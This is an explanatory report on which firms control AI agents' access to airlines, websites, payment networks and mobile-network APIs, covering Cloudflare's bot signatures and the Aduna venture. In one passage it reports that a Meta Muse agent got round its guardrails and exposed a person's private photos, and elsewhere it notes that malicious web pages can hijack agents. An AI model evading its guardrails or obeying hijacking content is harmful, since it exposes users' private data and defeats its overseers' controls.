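# Who controls AI agents' access to critical networks: judging gatekeepers and choosing remedies

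## AI agents, the networks they need and the firms that control access

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person or a firm, such as logging in to an account, buying something, booking a trip or calling another computer system. A chatbot can tell a traveller which flights leave tonight, while an agent can also change the ticket. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes agentic systems as models that "do, not just propose".

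The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent, and the user is the person or firm that gives it a task. The platform is the service on which the agent has to act, such as an airline, a shop, a bank, a messaging app or a cloud service. Even if the user trusts the agent and the provider has built it well, the task fails if the platform denies the agent access.

An agent can use a platform's ordinary website without prior arrangement, opening it in a browser and clicking through the pages as a person would. It can also use an API (application programming interface), a way for one program to request data or actions from another, which the platform has to build and can withdraw. Many of these connections now follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app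 stores* describes it as a common plug that lets a developer build one connection for every compatible AI application. Where there are hundreds of separate networks or services, a firm called an API aggregator may offer access to all of them through one contract and one interface.

### The personal agents of 2026

Businesses had experimented with AI agents for some time before consumers got much chance to, in the second half of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Muse in the United States on 8 September. The basic version is free, and Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse drew about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. OpenAI,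 the maker of ChatGPT, released Dots on 29 September, for paying users only. Its tasks include scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Von Thun's *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Duet and SpaceX's Grok Bot.

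Large platforms began refusing these agents the same autumn. Amazon blocked Muse within weeks of its launch, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would stop outside agents from logging in to customer accounts, and United Airlines barred unauthorised agents on 11 November. Other firms are cooperating. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports that Walmart has partnered with Muse and that the travel sites Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI.

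### Rebooking a flight, firm by firm

Suppose a storm cancels a flight and the traveller tells an agent to find a seat on a later one, change the ticket and pay any difference in fare. At least six firms, or kinds of firm, must allow the task to go ahead.

**The model supplier.** The agent sends the user's instruction, then the contents of each web page, to an AI model, which returns the next step. The biggest agent providers use their own models. Muse runs on Meta's Muse Spark and Dots on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A smaller provider usually rents a model, often from a company that also sells a competing agent. The policy report *AI Neutrality* (2026) treats this as an inherent conflict of interest and recommends a neutrality requirement for model suppliers, similar to the net neutrality rules that Tim Wu proposed for broadband companies in 2003. If a supplier refuses to serve an agent, the effect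 depends on the agent's design. Peter Steinberger's open-source agent OpenClaw lets users switch to another company's model with a one-line command (FitzGerald, 2026, *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*). An agent with a single built-in model can't continue the task.

**The cloud.** The agent needs a computer to run on, even when the traveller's phone is off. Muse and Dots each run on a virtual machine, a software-made computer in a data centre, with its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, that machine also holds the user's data and the logins for connected services, so a user who loses the machine loses those too. Meta also runs a separate program there, the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenClaw keeps connections, memory and preferences on the user's own device, so it doesn't depend on a cloud firm to store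 them.

**The bot verification service.** Before the agent's browser reaches the airline's website, its request usually reaches a security service that the airline has hired to admit some automated visitors and block others. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) describes how these services can mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Cloudflare, which sells this kind of protection, promotes one answer in *Building an open Agentic Internet*. Bots identify themselves cryptographically, and each site decides whether to admit them. The decision is formally the site's, but in practice the site chooses among the categories and settings that its security provider offers.

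**The platform account.** The agent now has to log in as the traveller. Muse and Dots can both use a saved password without exposing it to the AI model, so logging in is rarely the obstacle, but the agent also needs the airline's permission. United's revised website terms require automated agents to have written permission in advance, and its contract of carriage bars them from making, modifying or servicing tickets, which covers rebooking. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the rule applies even when the traveller supervises the assistant, and that United says it will cancel offending reservations without notice. Using a travel agent does not avoid the restriction, because United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) extends it to agencies and aggregators.

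A ban like this is hard to enforce because airlines, like banks, have trouble telling customers from their AI assistants (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*). Some agents will therefore get through, and travellers who use them risk having the airline cancel their tickets later.

**The payment network.** If the new flight costs more, someone has to accept the agent's payment. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number to hide the traveller's real card details. The card network or the traveller's bank can still decline the payment. These firms also set the terms on which an agent may spend. Link's buyer protections, for example, cover Muse's purchases, and Meta says Muse is the first agent to have them. Rules elsewhere are still forming. PayPal, Google and Amazon have each launched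 a protocol for purchases by agents, according to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026).

**The mobile network.** The airline or the bank may text a one-time code to the traveller's phone over the mobile operator's network, or ask the operator whether the number has recently moved to a new SIM card, a common sign of fraud. Operators sell such checks to software firms through APIs, and a firm with customers in many countries will often buy them from an API aggregator rather than sign a contract with each operator. Where there is no mobile coverage, a satellite operator may be the only company that can carry the traveller's messages.

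Other firms control how users reach an agent to give it a task. Muse reaches its users through Apple's and Google's phone operating systems and through WhatsApp, which Meta owns. OpenAI plans to let users talk to Dots in Slack and Microsoft Teams, which belong to other companies that sell AI products.

### Four powers

A gatekeeper is a firm that can admit, refuse, rank or charge those who want to reach others through it. Many of the firms in the flight example have more than one of these powers.

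A firm that admits AI agents can still set conditions on their access. In October, Southwest Airlines launched a plugin that lets ChatGPT users search and compare its flights but sends them to Southwest's own website to pay. A firm can refuse access by blocking agents technically, prohibiting them in its terms of use, or deciding never to build an API.

Among services that already have access to a network, ranking determines which come first. The European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for ranking rival shopping services below its own in search results. FitzGerald points out that an agent can steer people in the same way and that they are less likely to notice, because a search engine shows a page of alternatives while an agent often presents a single recommendation.

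Platforms can charge agent providers for access, and agent providers can take a share of sales. The review site Yelp allows access only to agents that take part in its paid data licensing programme, writes the commentator Steve Dempsey in The Journal, an Irish news site. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

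"Gatekeeper" also has a narrower legal meaning. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate certain large firms as gatekeepers, which places them under special duties. The phrase "designated gatekeeper" refers only to these firms. A firm can hold all four powers over agents without being designated. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from a law and economics research centre, warns that the Act may quickly become outdated because its drafters did not have AI specifically in mind.

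### When a gatekeeper is also a chokepoint

Almost every shop is a gatekeeper in a small way, but a chokepoint is a point of access with so few workable substitutes that refusal amounts to exclusion. The number of substitutes depends on the task. If Amazon refuses Muse, a user who needs a kettle still has Walmart. If United refuses it, a traveller who has yet to buy a ticket still has several other airlines, but one who already holds a United ticket can change it only with United or with a seller bound by United's rules. United is therefore a chokepoint for rebooking, though it may not be one for booking.

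For the flight example, a first look at the substitutes runs as follows.

| Point of access | Substitute if the firm refuses | Where the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Another company's model | The agent works with only one model |
| Cloud | Another cloud, or the user's own device | Logins and memory remain on the old machine |
| Bot verification service | The airline can overrule the block | The airline leaves the block in place |
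| Platform account | A new ticket from another airline | The traveller needs to change an existing ticket |
| Payment network | Another card or wallet | The seller accepts only a few |
| Mobile network | A code by email or from an app | The bank accepts only a text message |

It also matters whom a refusal excludes. United's policy excludes the agent and, through it, the agent provider. The traveller loses convenience but can still change the flight by hand in the airline's app. For someone who cannot easily use the app, that convenience may be most of the value, though United exempts accessibility tools. A refusal by a card network or a mobile operator can be harsher because it may exclude the person as well as the software.

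### Two directions of control

Existing platforms hold the accounts, stock and customer records, and they may shut out agents that come between them and customers they have spent years winning. United restricts AI agents from booking flights, citing security and federal safety rules. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also told The Wall Street Journal "I don't want to create another middleman", as quoted in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Both the security and the commercial motives can be real. In internal posts that Reuters saw before the launch, Meta staff described a Muse agent that got round its guardrails and exposed a person's private photos. On the other side, Dempsey asks why customers who may hire an accountant to examine their finances should not be free to have software do the same.

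The opposite worry is that everyone else will have to go through a few agent providers. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, describes the companies' aim as a "universal digital intermediary", one assistant through which people shop, travel, read the news and deal with government. Its owner could charge merchants steep commissions and favour partners and advertisers. Von Thun, Colville's colleague at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, adds that an agent is much harder to leave than a chatbot once it has learned a person's preferences and is connected to their bank, calendar and email. Regulators have started to look at the same risk. In an advisory opinion covered in PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the French competition authority describes how competing chatbots could become something closer to a gateway, but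 it does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

This second danger is still mostly a forecast. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, or about one transaction in 635,000. The true number may be higher, because Uber could count only the agents it recognised, and Amazon's complaint about Muse was that it did not identify itself. But it would have to be several orders of magnitude higher before an agent provider could dictate terms to Uber. Technical standards could reduce the danger or increase it. InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026) summarises a draft report by BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, which finds that open protocols may make it easier to enter the market and switch services, but may also strengthen whoever controls the interface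 the public uses.

The two directions are hard to treat separately because some firms both control platforms and provide agents. Google builds Gemini into Search and Android, Meta offers Muse inside WhatsApp, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. Amazon refuses Muse access and has its own assistant, Alexa. A rule that forces platforms to admit every agent could hand more customers to the largest agent providers, while a rule that lets platforms refuse any agent could protect the incumbents' own assistants from competition. Anyone choosing a remedy therefore has to consider which platforms and which agent providers would gain.

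Judging such a case starts with establishing how websites, their security providers and the aggregators in front of mobile networks grant access, and whether any of them is a chokepoint. The next steps are to examine the reasons a platform gives for refusing access, decide who should hold the right to refuse, and consider the danger to society if a few firms hold it. Only then does it make sense to choose between competition law, which can restore access after a firm has withdrawn it, and regulation, which sets the terms in advance. The last step is to check that the promised access works.

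## How websites and their security providers admit or block agents

Websites have been deciding which programs to let in since the 1990s, mostly with tools that separate people from machines. An agent rebooking a flight is a machine working for a person, and the airline's security provider has to distinguish it from a scraper built to copy every fare on the site.

### What the older controls miss

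The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that a site asks automated visitors to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a Cloudflare post conceding that a site can't use the file to identify its automated visitors, learn their purpose, or keep out those that disregard it. The file's rules apply to programs by name, and each program supplies its own name in the user-agent string, a line of free text that anyone can copy.

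Sites can also refuse requests from particular internet addresses. Cloud companies share addresses among their customers and reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses is out of date within a week, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Muse and Dots run in data centres, as many scrapers do, so blocking a data centre's addresses stops the agents as well as the scrapers. An agent on the traveller's own laptop uses the traveller's home internet address and gets through.

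A CAPTCHA, the puzzle or tick-box meant to stop programs, checks a visitor once. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, describes sessions in which a shopper browses in person and then hands the checkout to an assistant, so a check at the start is weak evidence of who is completing the purchase. At Cloudflare, they score behaviour throughout the visit instead. The company's Precursor system monitors signals such as cursor rhythm, and it made 206 million evaluations across about 73,000 sites in one 24-hour period.

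Scoring of this kind can show that software is controlling a visit, but the site still has to work out what the software is for. Maynard, writing for Cloudflare's rival Akamai in *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, says that an agent buying trainers for a real customer can look almost the same as a resale bot imitating it. Retailers already hear from customers whose agents could not finish a purchase, usually because bot protection flagged the software as automated without anyone deciding to block that agent. Such mistakes may soon do users more harm. Lee and Elmore say that Cloudflare plans to let site owners feed fake prices or stock levels to unwanted bots, and a shopping agent caught by mistake would pass the false information on to its user.

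### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces guessing with a cryptographic signature on each request. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, adopted it in September 2026, after companies had already been using it for more than a year. Rijo sets out the mechanism, which for the flight example works like this:

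1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on a web domain it controls.
2. The agent signs each web request with the private key and adds three lines to it. They hold the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the location of the public key.
3. The airline's security provider fetches the public key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key, so one fetch can serve every site it protects.
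4. The provider looks the operator up in its lists of known bots and agents.
5. The provider applies the airline's policy, which may be to admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or refuse it.

The signature must cover at least the site's domain, so one made for United's website won't work on Southwest's. It also expires. The draft standard recommends a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has already been used. Within that minute, a thief who copied a signed request could send it to the same site again.

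Operators can change keys without losing their standing, because security providers recognise them by the web address where the keys are hosted. The standard has no way to revoke a stolen key, so the operator removes it from its directory and waits for each provider to refresh its copy.

### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever holds the operator's private key. A scraper can still write "ChatGPT" in its user-agent string, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature. Signatures are therefore much better than user-agent strings for sites that want to admit some agents and refuse others.

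A valid signature doesn't show that an agent is safe. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and an agent that a malicious web page has hijacked will still sign its requests. The signature also may not cover what the agent is asking for. Signing the page address is optional, and the contents of a form are covered only if the agent adds a digest of them (a short code computed from the contents). A signed request to change a ticket might therefore leave the new flight and the price unsigned.

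The signature also doesn't identify the user or show what the user allowed. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* repeats Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which shuts out the other three. An agent provider with millions of users creates the same problem on a larger scale. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has begun to address it with a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

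Many agents sign none of their requests, or only some. Google signs a subset of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep address checks as their main method. According to findings by the security firm DataDome, described in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, but few carried a signature by the end of that month. Dots signs its requests when it works from OpenAI's cloud but not when it works on the customer's computer. Maynard quotes OpenAI advising customers whose cloud browser is blocked to have the agent use their own connected computer.

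A site that refused every unsigned agent could push some of them to where they are hardest to detect. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends checking signatures where they exist and also limiting the action itself, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo it. Those limits work even when the site can't tell who is clicking.

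### Cloudflare's directory and its defaults

Step 4 gives a security provider much of its influence, and Cloudflare's lists are the most developed. Cloudflare had long kept a directory of "verified bots", such as search crawlers, and in August 2025 it added a category for agents. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for a "signed agent": an end user generally directs it, the infrastructure it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and remote browsers from Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Cloudflare itself. Other operators apply through a form, and by November 2026 the directory of bots and agents had passed 800 entries and was receiving about 50 applications a week.

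A listing no longer guarantees entry. Until July 2026 Cloudflare allowed verified bots by default. Now, according to Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, verification only makes a bot eligible, and the site's rule for that type of traffic decides. Unverified bots remain blocked by default. The rules divide AI traffic into three classes:

- **Search** covers crawlers that index a site to answer questions later.
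- **Training** covers crawlers that collect material to train AI models.
- **Agent** covers software that acts for a person in real time, including assistants that operate a browser.

According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, a site owner can allow the Search or Agent class, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. The Training class has a further option that lets search engines index a site while telling them not to train on it.

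Since 15 September 2026, new Cloudflare domains have started with Search allowed and Agent blocked on pages with ads. Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reported that the same defaults would apply to existing free accounts whose owners had not chosen a setting. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that sites that had used the older "Block AI bots" switch also began blocking agents on pages with ads. Lee and Becker's reason for blocking agents there is that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

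In the flight example, an ad-funded fare comparison site that joins Cloudflare today will block the traveller's agent from pages with ads unless the owner changes the setting. A valid signature won't help, because Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* documentation says each block also covers verified bots. The default doesn't cover an airline's booking page without ads, so if a listed agent fails there, the cause is more likely to be the airline's own choice.

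### Charging for access

A site that can identify an automated visitor can also charge it for access. Cloudflare opened a private trial of "pay per crawl" on 1 July 2025, the same day it began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme. Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) describes how site owners can set a minimum price and AI companies a maximum bid. The trial was still private in August 2026, when Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* reported a shift towards "pay per use", under which publishers earn money when their material appears in an AI answer.

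A second Cloudflare product, the Monetization Gateway, lets owners charge for any page, dataset, API or tool behind Cloudflare without building their own payment system, according to *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026). Agents pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, through x402, an open payment protocol started by Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. By October the gateway was in a closed beta that charged agents per request, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

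Blocking has been worth money to publishers even before these products reach a wide market. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the publisher People Inc, told investors that AI companies were coming to negotiate because Cloudflare's blocks had restricted almost everybody else's use of its content. Vogel has an interest in this account, but it is a good reason for a site to want a provider that can enforce a refusal.

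### Signatures at the checkout

Card networks use the same method more narrowly, to check whether the software at the checkout is an agent they recognise. In October 2025 Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on Web Bot Auth. Each signature is labelled with its purpose, so a system that checks ordinary visits can discard a signature meant for something else. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

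A shop that recognises the agent is still at risk if the customer later denies having approved the purchase. The identity company Proof has tried to solve this problem with a protocol called x401. The customer approves the exact terms on their own device, and a wallet holding their verified legal identity signs them. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the signature becomes invalid, according to the company's announcement (PYMNTS, *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*). Proof says the system works with Muse, Dots, Grok and Claude. However, the business learns the customer's legal identity, which would be excessive for someone who only wants to compare fares.

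### One company's list

Critics accept that bots should identify themselves but object to who decides which ones get access. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, wrote before Cloudflare created its agent category and discussed the blocking of AI crawlers, but their argument also applies to agents. They object that one company maintains the block list, updates it on its own authority, sets the defaults and hopes to broker the payments. They worry that a newcomer competing with a Cloudflare partner might end up on the list, though they cite no case of this. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, calls the signature the right building block but objects that Cloudflare's programme requires applicants to reach a minimum volume of traffic and removes them if their traffic goes quiet. These rules make entry hardest for new and specialised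 agents.

The programmer Jordi Montes more bluntly called signed agents "an allowlist for the open web". Ingram quotes him in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, but notes that Montes had developed a payment service for agents and so had reasons to dislike restrictions on them. Ingram thinks Cloudflare's motives are mostly good but is still uneasy. Some years ago the company withdrew its protection from Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called this a "dangerous" decision for an infrastructure company to make. Few people miss the forum, but Cloudflare's next decision of this kind may be less popular.

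Cloudflare's commercial interests have grown since these critics wrote. It now sells digital wallets, as well as identity and governance tools, for agents (Burt, 2026, *Cloudflare launches digital wallet, tools for agentic AI identity and governance*). OpenAI, whose crawlers and agents Cloudflare classifies, pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed, according to Prince's comments in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026).

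Cloudflare replies that the standards are open and that it is "one option, not the whole stack". It argues that site owners can choose other identity providers and payment processors, and that its own products use the same systems as its customers, with no private route. Its best evidence is the registry format it proposed in October 2025 with Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes a registry as a plain list of web addresses that host agents' public keys. Anyone can write one, host it anywhere or send it by email, and a site can use several at once. An accompanying "card" gives the operator's name, a contact and the expected rate of requests, although operators supply these details themselves.

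How far this answers the critics depends on who sets the defaults, who can appeal and whether other providers accept the same credential.

Cloudflare sets the defaults, and owners on every plan can change them, but that matters less for a small site whose owner never opens the settings page. IT-Administrator's *Sichtbar bleiben, KI-Training verweigern* reports that, by Cloudflare's figures, 17 percent of sites using Cloudflare try to prevent AI training and fewer than 1 percent block search engines. There is no comparable figure for agents, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the owners who block agents meant to.

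The largest companies have also benefited more than others from rule changes. In July Cloudflare said that sites blocking AI training would also block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers, which gather pages for both search and training. By September it had created a label, "Accountable", for operators that meet conditions such as offering an opt-out from training that doesn't affect search ranking. Sites that use the new opt-out setting still admit the three companies' crawlers, even though Microsoft won't honour the robots.txt version of the opt-out until early 2027. Site owners may well want this because they depend on search traffic, which small agent providers can't offer.

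**Appeals.** If Cloudflare finds that a bot is abusing its access, the bot's operator will lose verified status and, with it, easy access to the more than 20 percent of web domains behind Cloudflare. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth". They promise a more open application process and tools for operators to check how Cloudflare has classified them. Neither they nor Lee describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. An operator who thinks the decision is wrong can ask individual sites to make an exception, which is realistic for an agent that needs only one airline's site but not for one that needs the whole web.

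Cloudflare has a strong case on portability. The fraud prevention company Seon also checks Web Bot Auth signatures, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have shipped support for the protocol. An agent can use one key everywhere, but its reputation doesn't carry over because each provider keeps its own list and policy. Registries could change that, since Cloudflare already publishes a list of the bots it trusts in the shared format and any site can import it. If most sites import that list and nobody maintains a good alternative, the open format will extend Cloudflare's influence to sites that aren't its customers.

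The critics therefore have a weak case against the signature protocol, Web Bot Auth, and a stronger one against the directory and the defaults. Changing the protocol would not address the problem. Explaining delistings, allowing outside appeals and setting up a second credible registry would come closer.

### Proof without a name

All of these systems favour operators willing to identify themselves. Lee and Becker acknowledge that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. One alternative is an anonymous credential, which lets its holder prove a fact, such as that a shop considers them a genuine customer, without disclosing who they are.

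Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, follow this pattern. A site where a person has a history of logins or purchases issues them a token, which their agent presents at another site. The second site can then admit the agent without learning the person's name. In many such schemes, the issuer signs the token in a disguised form so that it can't later match the token to the person, even by comparing records with the second site.

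World, an identity system from Tools for Humanity, offers proof that one unique human is behind an agent. Its AgentKit, released as a beta in March 2026, lets people delegate that proof to several agents, and a site can recognise that those agents belong to the same person. A ticket seller could then limit sales per person, which neither a signature from the agent provider nor a small payment would allow (U.Today, *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*). The top tier requires an iris scan on the company's own device (The Paypers, *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*).

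Anonymous credentials still have a gatekeeper, which is whoever issues them. Someone with no account at a participating site may get no PACT token, and someone who refuses an iris scan can't reach World's top tier. Anonymous tokens also give a site little information when a purchase goes wrong. They suit browsing and enforcing usage limits better than wire transfers, where a bank needs to know whose money it is moving.

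Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduced Trusted Agent Delegation, a proposal from Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, on 5 November. It would let sites ask for different levels of identification and hold the responsible user to account without banning everyone who shares the agent. Both companies sell products that such a framework would make more useful. They have formed a coalition to take the proposal to the IETF, but had not named its members at launch.

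## How telecom API aggregators sit between software and mobile networks

A website's security provider can usually recognise only the visiting software. The visitor's mobile operator knows something about the person, because it issued their SIM card, keeps their customer record and can see where their phone last connected. Operators have begun to sell this knowledge, along with better connections, through network APIs.

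### What operators sell

GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, publishes a model contract for these sales, the *Open Service Agreement Template* (2025), which covers about ten products. Most are checks against fraud. Number verification confirms that the phone someone is using to log in has the number they gave. A SIM-swap check returns when a number last moved to a new SIM card, or whether it moved within a period such as the past 24 hours. A recent move can mean that a thief is now receiving the victim's one-time codes. A location check returns whether the phone's last known position was within a chosen distance of a given place, from 2 to 200 kilometres.

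The quality-on-demand API lets a program request steady latency (the delay before data arrives) or a certain speed for one application's traffic, and the reply confirms whether the network can provide it. *6G* (2026), a survey of future network services, rates this API as mature, while the APIs for reserving a separate "slice" of a network were still at an initial stage in July 2026. Quality on demand is still hard to deliver. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous 6G Networks* (2026), operators typically have to set up slices or reserve capacity for the customers who ask, and the common standard doesn't specify how.

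A drone's satellite positioning can be jammed or faked, so a traffic manager can use such an API to check the drone's location against the mobile network. The check has a minimum radius of 2 kilometres, so it could expose a drone reporting a false position in another town but couldn't guide one between buildings. A remotely driven vehicle would need guaranteed connection quality more than a location check, since a late steering command is dangerous. If the operator declines a request for guaranteed quality, the vehicle still has an ordinary connection, which may not be good enough in a crowded city centre.

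Software agents mostly depend on these checks indirectly, through the banks and airlines that use them. In the flight example, the traveller could read a texted code and pass it to the agent. Number verification ties the login to the SIM card in the device instead, so there is no code to pass on. An agent like Muse or Dots runs on a virtual machine in a data centre and has no SIM card, so the traveller's own phone would have to complete the check. This protects well against thieves, but as businesses replace texted codes, it could also stop agents from logging in unattended, even where nobody has decided to exclude them.

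### One SIM-swap check, from contract to answer

Suppose the agent is about to pay the fare difference and the traveller's bank finds the payment suspicious. The bank wants to know whether the traveller's number has recently moved to another SIM card, so it buys that check from Vonage, a communications software company owned by the network equipment maker Ericsson.

The bank must have registered beforehand. Vonage's *Network Registry* describes two profiles, one giving the company's legal name, tax number and privacy policy, and the other describing the application, the checks it needs and the purpose of each. Vonage sends both to operators in the countries the bank has chosen, and each operator accepts or rejects the application separately. Vonage then forwards live requests only to operators that have accepted, so the bank might be able to check one operator's customers but not another's.

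This registration procedure suits a bank better than an AI agent. According to Vonage's *Introduction to the Network Registry*, the APIs are meant for "companies, not individuals, hobbyists, or independent developers", which rules out someone running an open-source agent at home. An application profile can't be edited, so any change requires a new one. A bank makes the same check every day for the same reason, but a general-purpose agent may not know what it needs until its user gives it a task.

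When the suspicious payment arrives, the bank's system sends the traveller's number to Vonage. If Aduna, the largest venture of this kind, supplies the connection, the request goes through Aduna to the operator. The operator needs to know whom the request concerns and why. In *OIDC Backend flow Authentication*, Orange's guide for developers who connect directly to the French operator, the caller's system sends the phone number and a declared purpose, such as fraud prevention, to get an access token. The operator looks up the last SIM change and sends the answer back by the same route. It supplies only that fact, and the bank decides whether to approve the payment.

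Some checks also need the phone user's consent. CAMARA, the open-source project that defines the interfaces, expects operators to capture, store and manage consent where the law requires it. Under the GSMA template, responsibility for consent depends on the check. For device status, which shows whether a phone is roaming, the aggregator must make sure the user has agreed. For location, the operator is supposed to build "implicit consent" into its own contract with the customer. People may therefore have agreed to location checks through their phone contract without knowing which company would request them or that an AI agent's activity might trigger one.

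The controls along the route look like this:

| Control | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the company asking | The reseller collects the details, and each operator accepts or rejects them |
| Identity of the phone's user | The operator, from the SIM card and its customer records |
| Consent | The operator keeps the record, though the contract may require the aggregator to obtain it |
| Price | The operator and its direct customer negotiate a wholesale price, and a reseller charges its own customers |
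| Cutting off the caller | The operator, immediately in some cases, or the reseller under its own terms |

The operator has most of the power to cut off a caller. Under the template, it can suspend service as soon as it gives notice if use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose the operator to liability. If one end user breaks the rules, it can suspend that user or the whole service. Either party can end the contract for any reason after an agreed notice period, and the operator can also end it if the other party won't accept new terms. Unresolved disputes go to confidential arbitration in Zurich. A large bank would probably negotiate better terms than the template's, but an agent start-up might not be able to.

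The template also gives operators the information they would need to treat callers differently. To serve a new developer, an aggregator submits a form with the developer's name and, for some services, its intended use, expected monthly volume and pricing model. Operators have good reasons to want these details, since they are releasing customers' personal data. But an operator that also sells its own fraud service could use the form to identify a rival.

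### Aduna's owners and resellers

In September 2024 Ericsson and a group of large operators announced a venture, later named Aduna, to combine and sell network APIs worldwide. Ericsson (2025) announced on 29 July that twelve operators had completed their investments, making Aduna a 50:50 joint venture between Ericsson and the operators as a group. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson completes Aduna joint venture with 12 telcos*, four are European (Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone), three are American (Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile) and two are Indian (Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel). The others are Japan's KDDI, Singapore's Singtel and Australia's Telstra. América Móvil was part of the 2024 announcement but isn't among the twelve.

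Aduna sells mainly through other companies. Google Cloud, Microsoft, Infobip, Sinch and Vonage offer its APIs to their own customers, often as part of a larger service. The analyst Leonard Lee, quoted in Fierce Network's *Ericsson's Aduna API JV goes online with 12 telcos in tow*, calls Aduna a "global API exchange" that provides the plumbing and leaves its partners to build the fraud prevention services. Google and Microsoft also provide AI agents, so a smaller agent provider could end up buying network checks from a competitor.

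By March 2026, Aduna (2026) had services in the United States, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the Netherlands, with seven more countries planned for the following months. It put its total coverage, including the planned countries, at 40 mobile operators. In July it launched number verification with all three major US operators. According to TelecomTV's *US telcos unite around Aduna anti-fraud breakthrough*, earlier versions often failed when a phone was on Wi-Fi, but the new one works across network types and all major phone operating systems. In October Aduna (2026) announced three more US products, which match customer identities, detect when a number has moved to another device and reveal call forwarding.

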